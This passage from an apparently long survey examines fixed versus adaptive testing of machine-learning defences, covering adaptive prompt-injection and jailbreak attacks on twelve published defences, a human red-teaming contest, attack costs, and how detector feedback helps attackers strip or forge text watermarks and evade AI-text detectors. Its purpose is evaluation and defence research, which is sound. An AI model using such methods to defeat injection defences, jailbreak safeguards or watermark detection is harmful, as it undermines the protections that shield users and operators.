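Yu and colleagues built an attack around this condition. On CIFAR-10, one dummy-class defence had 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 29.52% under the new attack. The new attack overtook AutoAttack within three steps, although AutoAttack used 4,900, so the problem was AutoAttack's objective rather than a lack of computing power. The amount by which AutoAttack overestimated robustness varied with the training method, and another dummy-class defence fell only from 50.18% to 39.83%.

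The basic idea was nearly ten years old. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had a single extra class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, the detector caught 98.5% of them when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attack aimed directly at it succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. That attack avoided the extra class by picking a real class in advance and raising its score above that of every other class. A test is therefore most useful against defences that resemble the ones it was built for. Once it becomes standard, developers may also come up with defences whose flaws it happens to miss, even if nobody intends to cheat.

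Privacy research has a version of the same problem. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a trained face recogniser tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, note that researchers often test defences with one published attack at its published settings. They changed the attack's penalty and made its steps ten times larger. On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model.

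| Model | Recognised after the standard attack | Recognised after the adjusted attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

A model defended with NegLS still leaks less than one with no defence. But although NegLS looked better than TL-DMI against the standard attack, it is considerably worse against an attacker who makes two simple changes. Testing against a fixed attack can therefore rank defences wrongly as well as overstate how good they are. NegLS suppresses the gradients that the attacker follows, in much the same way as the defences that misled researchers in 2018.

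The choice of judge mattered too, as it did when researchers scored jailbreaks. For one model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of them. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct, but the gap means that a low leakage figure may come from a judge that misses what the attacker recovered.

A further example comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for language models. A tokenizer's list of pieces can reveal which documents its developers used to build it. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, found that existing defences still leak this information to attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. For instance, removing rare pieces from the list hides the most obvious clue but changes how the tokenizer splits the affected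 text, and an attacker can look for that change instead.

### What a proof can add

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified robustness provides a lower bound, through a proof for each image that no permitted change will fool the classifier.

The proof is easy for the toy classifier. Changes of up to 0.03 per colour value can lower its total by at most 4.6, so if a truck picture has a total of 5, no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. For a deep network, one method calculates the range of values each layer could produce under all permitted changes, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's. If the lowest possible score for the right class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified. The ranges tend to become too wide from layer to layer, so a proof may fail on an image that no attack could break,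 which is why the share of certified images is a lower bound.

Lower and upper bounds on a classifier's robust accuracy together show how much remains unknown. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack found adversarial examples that put it at no more than 93.96%, which left only about 64 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. The original paper's attacks had given 96.38%, which was slightly too high. The lower bound required a proof, because no number of failed attacks can show that every attack would fail.

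Handwritten digits are an easy case. When Carlini and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2019, most methods of proving robustness worked only on networks designed for the purpose. Checking an arbitrary network of even modest size often took too much computation. Proofs for larger photographs covered only changes far smaller than those the best unproven defences appeared to withstand. Carlini and colleagues still preferred proofs where possible.

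They also point out that a proof usually covers a specific set of images, such as the test set. It doesn't guarantee anything about the next picture a user submits, although the software can sometimes run the same calculation on that picture when it arrives.

A more serious problem is the choice of permitted changes. Researchers use the limit "at most 3% per colour value" largely because it is easy to define and measure. Carlini and colleagues accept that it does not match real threats very well, but argue that it is still useful because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too. However, withstanding tiny changes doesn't show that a classifier would withstand a freer attacker. The phishers who cropped, masked and blurred their images changed many pixels by far more than 3%, so a certificate based on that limit would not have covered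 their attack.

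## Fixed and adaptive tests of language-model defences

A prompt injection can be any text that fits in an email or on a web page, so defenders cannot base a proof on a defined set of changes an attacker may make, as image researchers can. Most evidence about language-model defences therefore comes from attacking them. By 2025 developers commonly tested defences with fixed collections of old attack texts, or with general-purpose attack programs that they had not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that this left the field worse off than research on image classifiers had been ten years earlier.

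### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences, two with jailbreaks and ten with prompt injections.

| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
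| Prompting | Extra wording or markers remind the model of its real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Detector | A separate model looks for attacks in the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
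| Hidden test | The system runs a secret check that an attack should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

The attacks came from four families. One follows gradients, one trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work, one has a language model keep revising its best attempts, and one relies on people. All four repeatedly propose some texts, score them against the defended system, select the most promising, and update the method.

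In their original tests, most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The simplest examples are Spotlighting, which uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for AI agents, the fixed attack supplied with the test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

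The 1% came from running Spotlighting on a model whose developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection. The results for two ordinary models are more informative. In those tests, the search attack counted as successful on a test case if any of up to 800 queries made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search attack |
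|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new defence on that model would have reported a perfect score whether or not the defence worked, so the score would have had a likelihood ratio of 1. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. A low attack success rate under a fixed attack therefore means little unless the tester also reports the rate for the undefended model.

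Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences do not make a model more robust. Their Gemini results fit this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a large drop for 80 test cases. They believe the attack would also reach a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini with a bigger budget, which may be right, but they did not test it.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. A detector that raises so many false alarms will also stop some attacks by accident. Nobody knows how much of PIGuard's resistance would remain if its developers adjusted it to a false alarm rate that users would accept.

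### More than 500 people try

For the human part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 40 challenges, participants tried to make an agent take a particular action by writing text that would appear in material it read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and then try again, but they were not told whether a defence was in place.

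Participants beat every challenge, but most of their submissions failed. Against MELON, for instance, the success rate ranged from 0.0% to 2.4% across six models. A report on a single submission would almost certainly have described a failure, even though other people were beating the defence.

The success rate per submission is also a poor way to compare defences. In 17 of 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended version of the same challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded against the defended one. With Protect AI's detector in front of one Gemini model, the share rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that the same people had improved by the time they reached the second, than that the detector helped the attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced participants and people who spammed the form may have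 sent most of the submissions.

Three of the defended rates appear as 0.0%, even though participants beat every challenge. Rounding or scoring may explain this. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's own task, whereas the study's main results counted any attack that achieved the attacker's goal.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack had tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. In about nine scenarios, at least one person succeeded where the search failed within its limit of 800 queries. The rule of three would put the search's success rate in those scenarios below 0.4% only if the 800 attempts were independent. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so many of the later attempts were probably variations on ideas that had already failed.

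The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because up to 500 people attempted each scenario and the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The human results still matter, because they show that even a strong automated attack can miss weaknesses that a person would find.

### Later comparisons

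Other researchers have also found a gap between fixed and adaptive tests, though usually a smaller one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhan and co-authors in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight prompt-injection defences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested seven defences on two small open models. For each defence they recorded the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 points.

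Some of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they describe as a vulnerable subset. Fixed attacks would presumably also have succeeded more often on those 40. Running both on the same cases would show how much of the gap comes from adapting.

An adaptive test can also reverse the ranking of two defences, as the adjusted attack on face recognisers did. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to behave as if an attack were absent. BCT trains the model to give the same output with and without the attack, and ACT trains it to have the same internal activity. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against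 BCT and 29.6% against ACT. An attacker model trained against each defence succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

The fixed and adaptive figures come from different sets of tasks, which makes the reversal somewhat less clear. It also did not happen on every model. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT did better under adaptive attack but made the model much worse at ordinary tasks, and on a Gemma model neither defence held up. Still, the same kind of attacker beat the undefended models nearly every time, so 37% is a real improvement and shows that adaptive tests can reveal partial robustness.

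*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how attackers' success grows over repeated attempts. Three leading models attacked and defended in every combination across 21 tasks, such as keeping a password secret or scoring suppliers fairly. Each of the 945 battles lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each round.

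| Defender | Attacker succeeded in the first round | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success was still rising at round 15, so the last column isn't a ceiling.

Extra attempts alone would explain some of this increase, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the tasks. An attacker who had 15 attempts per battle and could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker with the same number of attempts but no record of them won none of 36. Under the rule of three, those 540 failed attempts would bound the success rate at about 0.6% per attempt. That bound may be right for an attacker with no record of earlier attempts, but it is much too low for one who can learn from them.

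Memory helped the defender too. In another control, the attacker won 57% of battles when the defender started fresh each round and 31% when the defender could remember the conversation. Whether an attacker can open a new session for every attempt is therefore an important part of the threat model.

They also turned adaptive attacks into fixed ones by saving the inputs from 62 successful battles and replaying them unchanged. The saved attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. This may explain much of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests, because public collections of attack texts consist largely of attacks found against other models.

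Adding such attacks to a model's training does not necessarily help. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on texts that an adaptive attacker had produced. The attacker had mostly repeated two templates, and the model learned to resist those, but the success rate of one family of attacks absent from the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their finished defence rewards the attacker for variety during training and teaches the model to check each action against the user's request. It kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks they tried below 10%. This is a good result, but no outside team has challenged it yet.

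### Why the gap varies so much

The number of attempts allowed explains part of the difference between Jain and colleagues' 8% to 17% and the 90% that Nasr and colleagues often reached. Jain's attacker had 15 attempts, while Nasr's had up to 800. On GPT-5 Mini with MELON, the search attack needed a median of 110 queries when it succeeded, so a test that stopped at 15 queries would have missed most of those successes.

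Information and feedback also help the attacker. The search attack beat MELON on Llama 3.3 70B 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of it. Nasr and colleagues' attacker also received a confidence score from the detectors. This helps much more than a plain "blocked" because it can show that an attempt is getting closer before it succeeds.

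A model's size is at best a rough guide to how hard it is to fool. The gap that He and colleagues found was smaller on the larger of their two models, but those models came from different companies, so their training may explain the difference. GPT-5 Mini, the small version of GPT-5, resisted the search attack better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's flagship.

The success rate here also depends on whether we count challenges or submissions, since contest participants beat every challenge but most of their submissions failed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out another problem with the usual measure, which is that it counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses the entire query budget. Two defences could both fail 90% of the time, one after a single attempt and the other after hundreds, and the second would slow attackers down much more.

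Researchers also differ in which attack success rate they report. He et al. report that adaptive attacks on their finished defence succeed on average 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on the other, but for individual attacks they say only that each rate stays below 10%. The rate for the best attack matters more for robustness, but it tends to rise as testers try more attacks, so a defence tends to look worse in a study with six attacks than in a study with two. The rules of a test can also lower the measured rate. *AutoDojo* occasionally found lower success for its adaptive attacks than for the fixed one, because it required every new attack text to differ from the old ones, even where an old one already worked.

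### When an adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attack can fail because it gets no feedback to learn from. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore injected instructions, which reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on one model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried a published program that optimises attacks against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, its reward stayed at exactly zero. The program learns from attempts that earn a reward, so in those cases it could not improve, because near misses scored the same as hopeless attempts.

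Dhouib and colleagues wrote that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks, rather than reporting a 0% success rate under adaptive attack. Their statement is slightly too strict, since a very weak defence would probably have let some attempts through and given the program something to learn from. But they were right not to present the run as a test that the defence had passed.

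*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more informative failed attack. It used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a separate program that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Because the same attacker had beaten the other defences, its failure here is hard to attribute to a weak attack. Check Point Research had no such comparison when Skynet's message failed. The result covers a narrow problem, because checking a reply for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether the user wanted an agent to send a particular email.

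Other defences also put the important decision outside the model, for example by having the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their study because the attacks they used were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews this group and finds that most of the evidence for them comes from fixed attacks. It also notes that nobody has shown they would break in the same way. They may well be stronger, especially against attacks that try to change the plan, but nobody can know by how much without independent adaptive tests.

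Sometimes an attack fails because the model did not reply. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* distinguishes these failures from cases where the model resisted the attack. The study sent 7,826 harmful requests to each of its models, using several kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacker model tries several versions of a request and develops the most promising. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once and gets no feedback. A later edition added Fable 5.1.

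| Attack and count | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, all attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, attempts that drew a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, attempts that drew a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Judged on all attempts, Fable 5 looks considerably more robust to tree search than Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew any text in reply, the two are almost equal. The overall rate is the share of attempts that drew a reply multiplied by the success rate among those replies. The published figures imply that Opus 4.8 replied to about 84% of tree-search attempts and Fable 5 to about 52%:

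$$0.84\times10.1\%\approx8.5\%,\qquad 0.52\times9.7\%\approx5.0\%$$

Nearly all of Fable 5's advantage therefore came from replying less often. The exception is persuasion, where Fable 5 did much better than the others even when it replied.

An operator has good reason to count silence as a defence, since it protects people from harmful answers. But if the developer later makes the model less evasive, perhaps because customers complain about unanswered questions, the overall attack success rate could rise towards 9.7% without any new attack. Comparing the models only on their replies also has a weakness, because they replied to different attempts. If Fable 5 had answered everything, its success rate might differ from 9.7%. It would be higher if the requests it did not answer were the easiest to exploit, and lower if they were mainly blatant requests that it would have refused anyway.

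Fable 5.1's higher rates also call for some caution, because the study used a newer attacker model against it. But a fixed test would clearly have missed most of the problem, because the fixed disguises failed more than 99.8% of the time against both models they were tried on, in nearly 47,000 attempts on each.

As Dhouib and colleagues point out, an AI agent that stops using its tools or ends its task early gives an attacker fewer chances, so it can have a low attack success rate and still be useless. Testers should therefore report both how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack.

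### What real attackers would do

Adaptive tests assume a persistent attacker who gets useful feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues object that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority. One of their examples is the phishers who cropped and blurred images. Nasr and colleagues state that they assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to beat. An operator might fairly reply that a 95% success rate for that kind of attacker is little help in predicting what will happen next month.

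The part of the objection about gradients is now weak. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, RPO, and an attack without them did slightly better (98% versus 96%). *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker who can't compute gradients could try random changes and keep the best. Some of Nasr and colleagues' attacks relied on other information that outsiders may lack, such as the probabilities that a model gives to particular words, but the contest participants succeeded without it.

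The budgets are also smaller than "unlimited" suggests. In the search experiment, the median number of queries needed for a success ranged from 13 to 110 across all the models and defences. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building tests of AI agents, produced optimised prompt injections for 32 to 39 cents each. Even if only one in ten worked on its intended target, a success would cost less than $4. Two automated searches for jailbreaks in *AutoRISE* (2026) cost $115.85 together and took about 15 hours. Trying the results on another model cost a further $1 to $3.

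In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one area, such as cyberattacks. An attacker combining known techniques at random would spend about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models. They deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's replies. Tree search, which does adapt, produced harmful answers from Fable 5 for 393 individual requests. A large test of fixed combinations can therefore find no universal jailbreak for a model that still produces harmful answers when an attacker adjusts each request.

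These prices count against the claim that adaptive attacks are too expensive for real criminals, but they do not show that criminals are using such attacks. The figures cover only computing and leave out the attacker's time, the skill needed to set up the search, and the risk that the target will notice hundreds of strange requests and close the account. An attacker who can already get what he wants with a cropped logo has no reason to pay even 35 cents for an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, so a good result in a fixed test can still be evidence of low current risk.

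The strongest remaining part of the objection is probably that attackers lack access. The search needs responses to score, and an outsider may never see those of a company's internal detector. Partly for this reason, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes simple changes made blindly as the most practical attack on network intrusion detectors. An attacker could practise on a different model first, but how much that helps depends on the two models. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

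Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to build threat models around what an attack costs, and adaptive tests could easily supply the numbers. A developer could report the success rate after one attempt, after 15 and after 800, along with what those attempts cost and what feedback the attacker received. Operators could then look up the success rate for the attackers they expect to face now, and see how much it would rise if those attackers made more attempts.

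## Detectors that attackers can query

An attacker may learn a lot from a failed attempt or nothing at all. A website that checks essays for AI-written text might show any visitor a percentage, while a malware scanner inside a company might give an outsider no response. Both failures would look the same in a news report, but the attacker who saw the percentage can use it to improve the next attempt. What others should conclude from a failure therefore depends partly on whether the attacker had query access, which made a big difference to Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters.

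### What each kind of answer reveals

A combination lock with four dials, each with ten digits, gives a rough idea of how much different answers are worth.

| Level of access | What the attacker sees after a failed attempt | Most tries needed to open the lock |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | He can't tell whether any try has worked |
| Verdict | The lock is still shut | 10,000 |
| Score | How many dials are right | Fewer than 40 |
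| Full internal detail | Which dials are right | 10 |

Suppose the thief has tried twenty combinations and the lock is still shut. He has ruled out only 0.2% of the combinations if that is all he learns from each try. If he also sees how many dials are right each time, he may be close to opening it. Real detectors differ from locks because many different inputs may get past them, but more detailed output helps the attacker in the same way.

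Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe how attackers use scores against image classifiers. Let *f(x)* be the gap between the probabilities that the classifier gives to its top answer and to the runner-up. The attacker makes a small change *u* of size *μ* and calculates

$$h=f(x+\mu u)-f(x)$$

If *h* is negative, the gap has narrowed, so the attacker keeps the change and tries another. An attacker who sees only the top answer can't calculate *h* and learns nothing until that answer changes.

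Javeri and colleagues ran six versions of such attacks on an undefended classifier of small colour images, with up to 1,000 queries per image. The attacks succeeded on 80% to 99% of images, and the successful ones took 112 to 546 queries on average. Almost all of the individual queries therefore failed. Because even a weak classifier produces long runs of failures during a search like this, a single failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

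### How a text watermark works

Watermark detectors are useful for studying query access because researchers can decide how much the detector reveals. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A model normally settles such choices with a random number. With watermarking, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words, so anyone who has the key can later check whether the word choices match it.

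A scheme called Gumbel-max uses the key to give each candidate word *v* a number *r*ᵥ between 0 and 1. If the model would normally choose the word with probability *p*ᵥ, the software picks the word with the largest value of

$$r_v^{1/p_v}$$

Averaged over all possible keys, this picks each word exactly as often as the model would have done anyway. The detector recalculates the number *r*ₜ for each word in a finished text and adds up

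$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln(1-r_t)$$

Each term averages 1 in text without the watermark, so 360 words (or, strictly, tokens, which may be pieces of words) should give a total of about 360. Watermarked text has more words with *r*ₜ close to 1, which add much more to the total. Only about one unwatermarked text of this length in 1,000 would score above 421, so a detector could use 421 as its threshold.

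Replacing a word disturbs the pattern there and in the next few words, since their numbers depend on the words before them. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of the pattern that survives random edits as (1 − *ρ*)ʰ⁺¹, where *ρ* is the share of words replaced and *h* is the number of preceding words the scheme uses. If *h* is 3, replacing one word in ten leaves 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the pattern, which is usually enough to detect in a text of a few hundred words.

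### Removing the mark with and without a detector

AI companies mostly keep their watermark detectors private because they think attackers would use them to remove the watermark. Milis and his co-authors, most of them at Meta, tested how much a public detector would help attackers. They had a language model write 1,000 watermarked answers to open-ended questions, averaging about 360 tokens. They tried to remove the watermark by replacing up to a tenth of the words or by having another model rephrase the whole text.

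The table shows how often the detector missed the watermark afterwards. The green-list scheme uses the key to put a quarter of the vocabulary on a "green" list for each position and makes the model favour those words. Some versions use two keys and switch between them at random.

| Watermark | Word edits: no access | Word edits: verdict | Word edits: full detail | Rephrasing: no access | Rephrasing: verdict | Rephrasing: full detail |
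|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Green list, one key | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Green list, two keys | 34.4% | 40.4% | 98.7% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Blind word edits appeared to remove the one-key Gumbel-max scheme's mark in about 1.5% of attempts (1.7% for the two-key version). Their real effect was even smaller, because detectors miss some marks that nobody has tampered with. When the attacker could see each word's score, the same number of edits removed the one-key mark 72.2% of the time. Even a large, well-run test of blind attacks can therefore be almost no guide to how an informed attacker would do.

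Seeing only the detector's verdict helped the attacker far less. It raised the success rate of word edits on this scheme by only 0.1 percentage points, because he could use it to decide when to stop but not to choose the words. It added 11 points for rephrasing, where he could try increasingly free versions and keep the first one that passed, and it left the text slightly closer to the original.

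Milis and colleagues reasonably consider this a small extra risk, since rephrasing already worked 70% of the time without a detector. A defender might judge the result more harshly, because seeing the detector's verdict let attackers reduce the share of texts that kept a detectable mark from 29.6% to 18.6%. That removed more than a third of the marks that would have survived blind rephrasing. Whether this matters depends on how useful a watermark is when most rephrased texts lose it anyway.

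Full detail helped less against the one-key green-list scheme, where it raised the success rate of word edits only from 8.6% to 15.9%. Milis and colleagues say a single score for the whole text is nearly as useful as full detail, because an attacker can compare the scores of two versions and work out what one word contributed. This takes at least twice as many queries.

They also tested forgery, in which an attacker adds the watermark to human writing, perhaps to make it seem that a company's model wrote something defamatory. Forgery almost never worked without access to the detector, and it worked at most 1.1% of the time when the detector returned only a verdict. When the detector returned full detail, the success rate ranged from 1.3% to 78.6%, depending on the scheme and the method. A public detector that shows word-by-word scores would therefore be a bad idea even for a company that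 had given up on preventing watermark removal.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise for schemes with two keys. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. Each key controls about half of the words, so the public can detect the mark from its half, while the company checks both halves.

The company can also compare the two halves. In text that nobody has tampered with, their scores should be about equal. An attacker who uses the public detector to remove the mark lowers the public score more than the private one, and an attacker who uses it to forge the mark raises only the public score. The company calculates the difference

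$$T=S_{\text{public}}-S_{\text{private}}$$

and checks whether it is larger than chance would explain. To do this, the software swaps the public and private scores of randomly chosen words many times and sees how often the difference is as extreme as the real one.

| What the attacker did | Public detector missed the mark | Full detector missed it | Tampering test missed it too |
|---|---|---|---|
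| Nothing | 9.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Replaced one word in five, blindly | 62.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Replaced one word in five, with full public detail | 99.9% | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| Rephrased blindly | 92.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Rephrased with full public detail | 100% | 100% | 63.4% |

The attackers with public detail fooled the public detector nearly every time, but the company caught more of them than of the blind attackers. An attacker who saw only the public result would have thought the attack had succeeded. Outsiders who see only part of a system can also make the opposite mistake, when an attack is reported as a failure but later succeeds.

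These figures assume that the attacker ignores the tampering test. Milis and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about the test and adjusted how far they pushed the public score. The best of these removed the mark by rephrasing in 98.7% of cases, compared with 80.7% for blind rephrasing in the same comparison. The best forgery attack fooled the full detector 69.8% of the time, and the tampering test caught about a third of those texts, so 44.7% of forgeries succeeded. The company would not catch most of the forgeries that fooled the detector in this attack, although the paper's summary states that it would catch most forgeries made by the strongest informed attack.

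The adjusted attackers needed at least a score from the public detector. When it returned only a verdict of "watermarked" or "not watermarked", knowing about the tampering test gave them at most a slight advantage over blind attackers who changed the text by the same amount. A published half-key detector is therefore easier to defend if it returns only a verdict than if it returns full detail.

The proposal has other drawbacks. The public detector misses 9% of untouched watermarked texts, about five times as many as the full detector. The second test gives ordinary text another chance to be flagged, which roughly doubles the rate of false alarms. The tampering test can't recognise blind rephrasing, because rephrasing weakens both halves equally. An outsider could measure how well the public half works, but would still have to trust the company about the private half.

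### Commercial detectors of AI-written text

Most services that check essays for AI writing have no watermark key and instead look for style and word choices that are more common in AI-written text. *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, January 2026) tested an attack on five such detectors, including two commercial services, Writer and Scribbr. The attack trains a small model to rewrite AI text in a more human style, and uses the target detector's responses to improve the model.

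The rewritten texts evaded the two commercial detectors 89% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 59% for news stories on Scribbr to 100% for science and engineering texts. But the science texts also scored lowest on a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, at about 0.78, where identical texts score 1. Some of them may have evaded detection because the rewriting changed what they meant.

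The attack needed very few queries per text. The table compares it with older methods that adjust each text separately while querying the detector. The success rates are averages over six collections of text for two of the open detectors. Gu and colleagues don't state which detector they used to count the queries.

| Method | Queries per text | Success against a RoBERTa detector | Success against Binoculars |
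|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 1,018 | 15% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 2,914 | 26% | 0% |
| TextBugger | 5,276 | 29% | 0% |
| Charmer | 18,827 | 50% | 64% |
| MASH | 0 after training | 91% | 94% |

The zero excludes the queries used in training and an optional final step that polishes the text. Gu and colleagues calculate that the average number of training queries per text becomes negligible when an attacker rewrites 10,000 texts. Because the attacker collected feedback in advance, the detector's operator might see each finished text submitted only once. The other rows show that many queries don't guarantee success. TextFooler can use thousands of queries on a single text, yet it never got any past Binoculars, so we can infer little about MASH from its failures.

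*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures more clearly how much feedback adds, though only for open detectors. The main target detector missed 0.7% of unaltered AI texts and 3.0% of texts that a language model had paraphrased without feedback. Training the paraphrasing model on the detector's scores raised the miss rate for paraphrased texts to 72.5% with average similarity in meaning kept above a set minimum, and to 89.5% without that constraint.

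Blind paraphrasing did very badly against style detectors, although it removed most watermarks. This is probably because a language model's paraphrase still reads like a language model's work, but is unlikely to preserve another model's secret pattern. Milis and colleagues argue that a public verdict adds little to existing risk, but this may not hold for style detectors, because blind attacks on them leave much more room for improvement.

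The 3.0% also depends on where the operator sets the threshold. When Wang and colleagues set it so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it missed 7.8% of unaltered AI texts and 27.6% of the blind paraphrases. A detector can look much more resistant to the same attack if its operator accepts more false positives.

### Removal tools for Claude's watermark

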